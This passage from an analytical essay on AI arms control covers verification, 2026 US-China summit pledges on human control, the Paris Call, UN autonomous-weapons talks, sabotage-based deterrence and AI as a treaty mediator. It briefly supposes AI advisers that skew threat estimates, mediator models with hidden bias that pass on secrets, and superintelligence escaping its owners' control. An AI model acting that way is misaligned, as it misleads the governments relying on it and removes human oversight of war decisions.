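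Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about verification. They expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy, and inspections have worked before under those conditions. Their expectation fits a secret government programme better than the present situation, because the companies closest to superintelligence sell their models to the public and could use the same data centres to run those models and to develop superintelligence.

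### What governments have agreed so far

According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states (the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan) have said "in some form" that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The exceptions are Israel and North Korea. These promises are not backed by inspections and would not stop an AI system from shaping the warning or the options that reach the person who decides.

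One Soviet officer's decision shows why the promise to keep people in control is still worth having. In September 1983, a computer and satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, whose job was to notify the leadership, distrusted the system and declared a false alarm. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected off clouds. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* suggests that each country might therefore benefit from insisting that its adversaries keep people in control, even though it does not trust those people.

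The United States and China have gone a little further in talks about AI itself. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, President Trump and President Xi agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026).

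Such a channel could help if one country's AI agents broke into the other's infrastructure and the first country's government had to explain that this was not an attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asked whether the text defines an "incident" and who sits at each end of the channel. The announced terms answer neither question, and they do not require either side to build less or reveal anything. In the conflict game, non-binding talk could calm frightened rivals, but only if committed hawks were rare.

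In November the two presidents met again in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. No written statement from the talks includes this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI). The public therefore has only one side's summary. The words "major" and "involved" are also vague, and a general who approved an AI system's plan in ten seconds would count as involved.

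Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments clearly define which decisions must stay with people. He also said researchers still lack concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or prolong a war. Without such scenarios, negotiators would struggle to define which decisions to reserve for people.

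Meanwhile, the race continues. On 16 November, days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, and Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times. He thought Trump had more freedom to talk because he was confident that America was ahead. If so, the talks could suffer as China catches up, which is when they matter most.

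Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen on 19 November, which repeated that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. It set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said nobody would be forced to comply. China has long refused three-way talks on cutting nuclear weapons because its arsenal is much smaller than the other two. Whichever country was behind in AI could raise the same objection to an AI treaty, since a freeze would lock in the leader's advantage.

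The Paris Call of 9 November has more detailed commitments. Signatories promise to build a common framework for evaluating advanced models, publish non-sensitive results and strengthen early warnings of serious incidents. Developers promise to set up ways of shutting down their systems and to let qualified outsiders test them, as ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) reports. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) opens by affirming a "shared interest and common responsibility" in building safe AI.

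France, Canada, Bahrain, Finland, Norway and the Netherlands signed the declaration, along with ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* says it is unclear how anyone will enforce the commitments, and *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration lacks enforcement power. The declaration's published evaluations could still make dangerous capabilities more visible. But its commitments concern misuse and loss of control, and none of them calls for restraint in contests between governments.

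Work at the United Nations includes the major military powers but has only just begun. On 21 November, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to draft a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding (The Science Diplomat, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, 2026). Two days later Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026), but his call does not bind governments.

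### Threatening sabotage instead

AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, doubt that voluntary pauses can stop the race, and propose deterrence. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a state that tries to dominate others through AI can expect them to sabotage its project before it succeeds. They might secretly corrupt a training run or, in an extreme case, bomb a data centre. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other would retaliate.

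The threat of sabotage would make rushing ahead alone less valuable, much as a treaty does, but it requires no signature and little trust. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that sabotage is relatively easy, so the leading AI powers already deter each other in this way. To keep this deterrence stable, they recommend that states make clear in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside those data centres.

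The last recommendation brings deterrence closer to arms control. A state can sabotage a bid for dominance only if it detects the bid in time, so it needs much the same information as a treaty inspector. But a state that expects sabotage has good reason to hide its data centres, spread them out or put them underground, which makes that information harder to get.

Deterrence also depends on states being able to tell when a rival has crossed the line. A nuclear launch is a distinct event, whereas AI systems improve step by step, and the training run that leads to dominance may look much like the one before it. Companies in the United States and China have kept releasing stronger models. An observer cannot easily tell whether the threat has failed to deter them or their rivals do not regard these projects as bids for dominance.

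When it is unclear which projects justify an attack, a biased adviser has a great deal of power. If an AI system overestimated a rival's progress, as American analysts did with Soviet missiles in the 1950s, a government might attack a project that posed no immediate danger. A rival that expected such an attack might strike first.

Katzke and Futerman also expect rivals to consider sabotage or a limited attack, but they treat this as a reason not to race. An attacker might wrongly think it could keep the war small. They argue that the United States could avoid the danger in only three ways, each with a serious flaw. Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then it would have no need to race them. It might keep the project secret, but the chips, power and people involved would probably give it away. Or its rivals might think they could still win, but that requires a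 close race, with no time left for safety.

Tight security does not solve the problem, because a rival that cannot steal the research has more reason to attack. If its spies can steal the research, the rival keeps up and a government gains little by racing.

A state that avoided war could still lose control of its AI system. A decisive advantage over every other military probably requires AI to improve extremely fast, because slower progress would give rivals time to respond. That speed would leave researchers little time to work out how to control the AI.

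Winning might be bad for the winning country's own citizens even if the system did what its owners wanted. The few people in charge of it would have the same overwhelming advantage at home that their country had abroad, and Katzke and Futerman think this would make a coup far more likely. In the tables for North and South, finishing first was a prize for the whole country, but if Katzke and Futerman are right, most of its people may never receive that prize.

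They use illustrative payoffs of 10 for each state if both hold back, 2 for racing alone, 1 for each if both race, and 0 for holding back alone. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. This threshold is far below the two thirds in the second table because mutual restraint is worth so much more than any other outcome.

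The argument depends on those numbers, and therefore on the assumptions of those who want to race. A leader who believes superintelligence would be decisive but easy to control could accept half of the argument and keep racing. The argument also applies only to a sprint for superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman note that the more common aim in American politics is a general lead in technology, which states can pursue gradually. Two governments could agree that the sprint would be reckless and still end up in a slower race in drones, targeting software and automated command.

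### Could AI help governments agree?

AI might also make agreements easier to reach by mediating between rivals, drafting terms or checking that both sides comply. Models have already proposed conditional arms control in a test that allowed such proposals.

The largest study of AI mediation is *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), by Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, most at Google DeepMind. Small groups of people in Britain wrote down their opinions on a political question. A language model turned these into several group statements, predicted how each member would rank them and chose the one with the broadest support. The members criticised this statement, and the model revised it in response. Across the experiments, which involved 5,734 people, participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time. They also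 rated the model's statements as clearer and less biased, and their own views often moved closer together.

The human mediators were other participants, not professional diplomats, so the study does not show that AI beats an experienced negotiator. *Leveraging AI for Democratic Discourse* (2023), by Argyle, Bail and colleagues, reports a smaller effect. Americans with opposing views on gun control were paired for online chats, and a language model suggested more considerate phrasings that the sender could accept or ignore. Participants said the suggestions improved the conversations, but their views on policy did not change.

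Both experiments differ greatly from bargaining between states. The participants had no military secrets, did not answer to a parliament and could not lose a war by being too trusting. Most importantly, they did not have to keep to an agreement afterwards. A mediator that helps people understand each other could help most when rivals misjudge what the other wants, as Plous thought the superpowers did. It could help less in the situation shown in the first table, where each side already understands the other perfectly and would still cheat.

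A mediator could also help by keeping secrets. Suppose North will sign a treaty only if it can inspect at least six of South's data centres a year, and South will allow at most ten. If either reveals its limit, the other will push it to that limit, so North demands fifteen, South offers three and the talks fail. A mediator that heard both limits in confidence could propose eight. Each side would still gain by exaggerating its limit to the mediator. But governments might find it easier to trust software with their secrets, since both could inspect it beforehand and delete it afterwards.

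Governments that wanted to use an AI mediator would first have to agree on whose model to use. The strongest models come from American and Chinese companies, and each government would suspect the other country's model of favouring its maker or passing on secrets. The mediator would also advise both sides, so any hidden bias in it would affect the advice each receives.

AI could help sooner by checking compliance with a treaty, for example by comparing satellite images, electricity use and chip shipments. Satellites helped to disprove the missile gap in 1961, and software could search far more evidence than analysts could then. But because violations are rare, even an accurate system could raise mostly false alarms. Suppose one of 1,000 monitored data centres is breaking the rules. A system that catches 99 per cent of violations and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest sites will raise about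 eleven alarms, ten of them false. A government that responded to every alarm by speeding up its own AI development would start the race that the treaty was meant to prevent. Inspectors would therefore need the right to visit a suspect site quickly, before either side responded.
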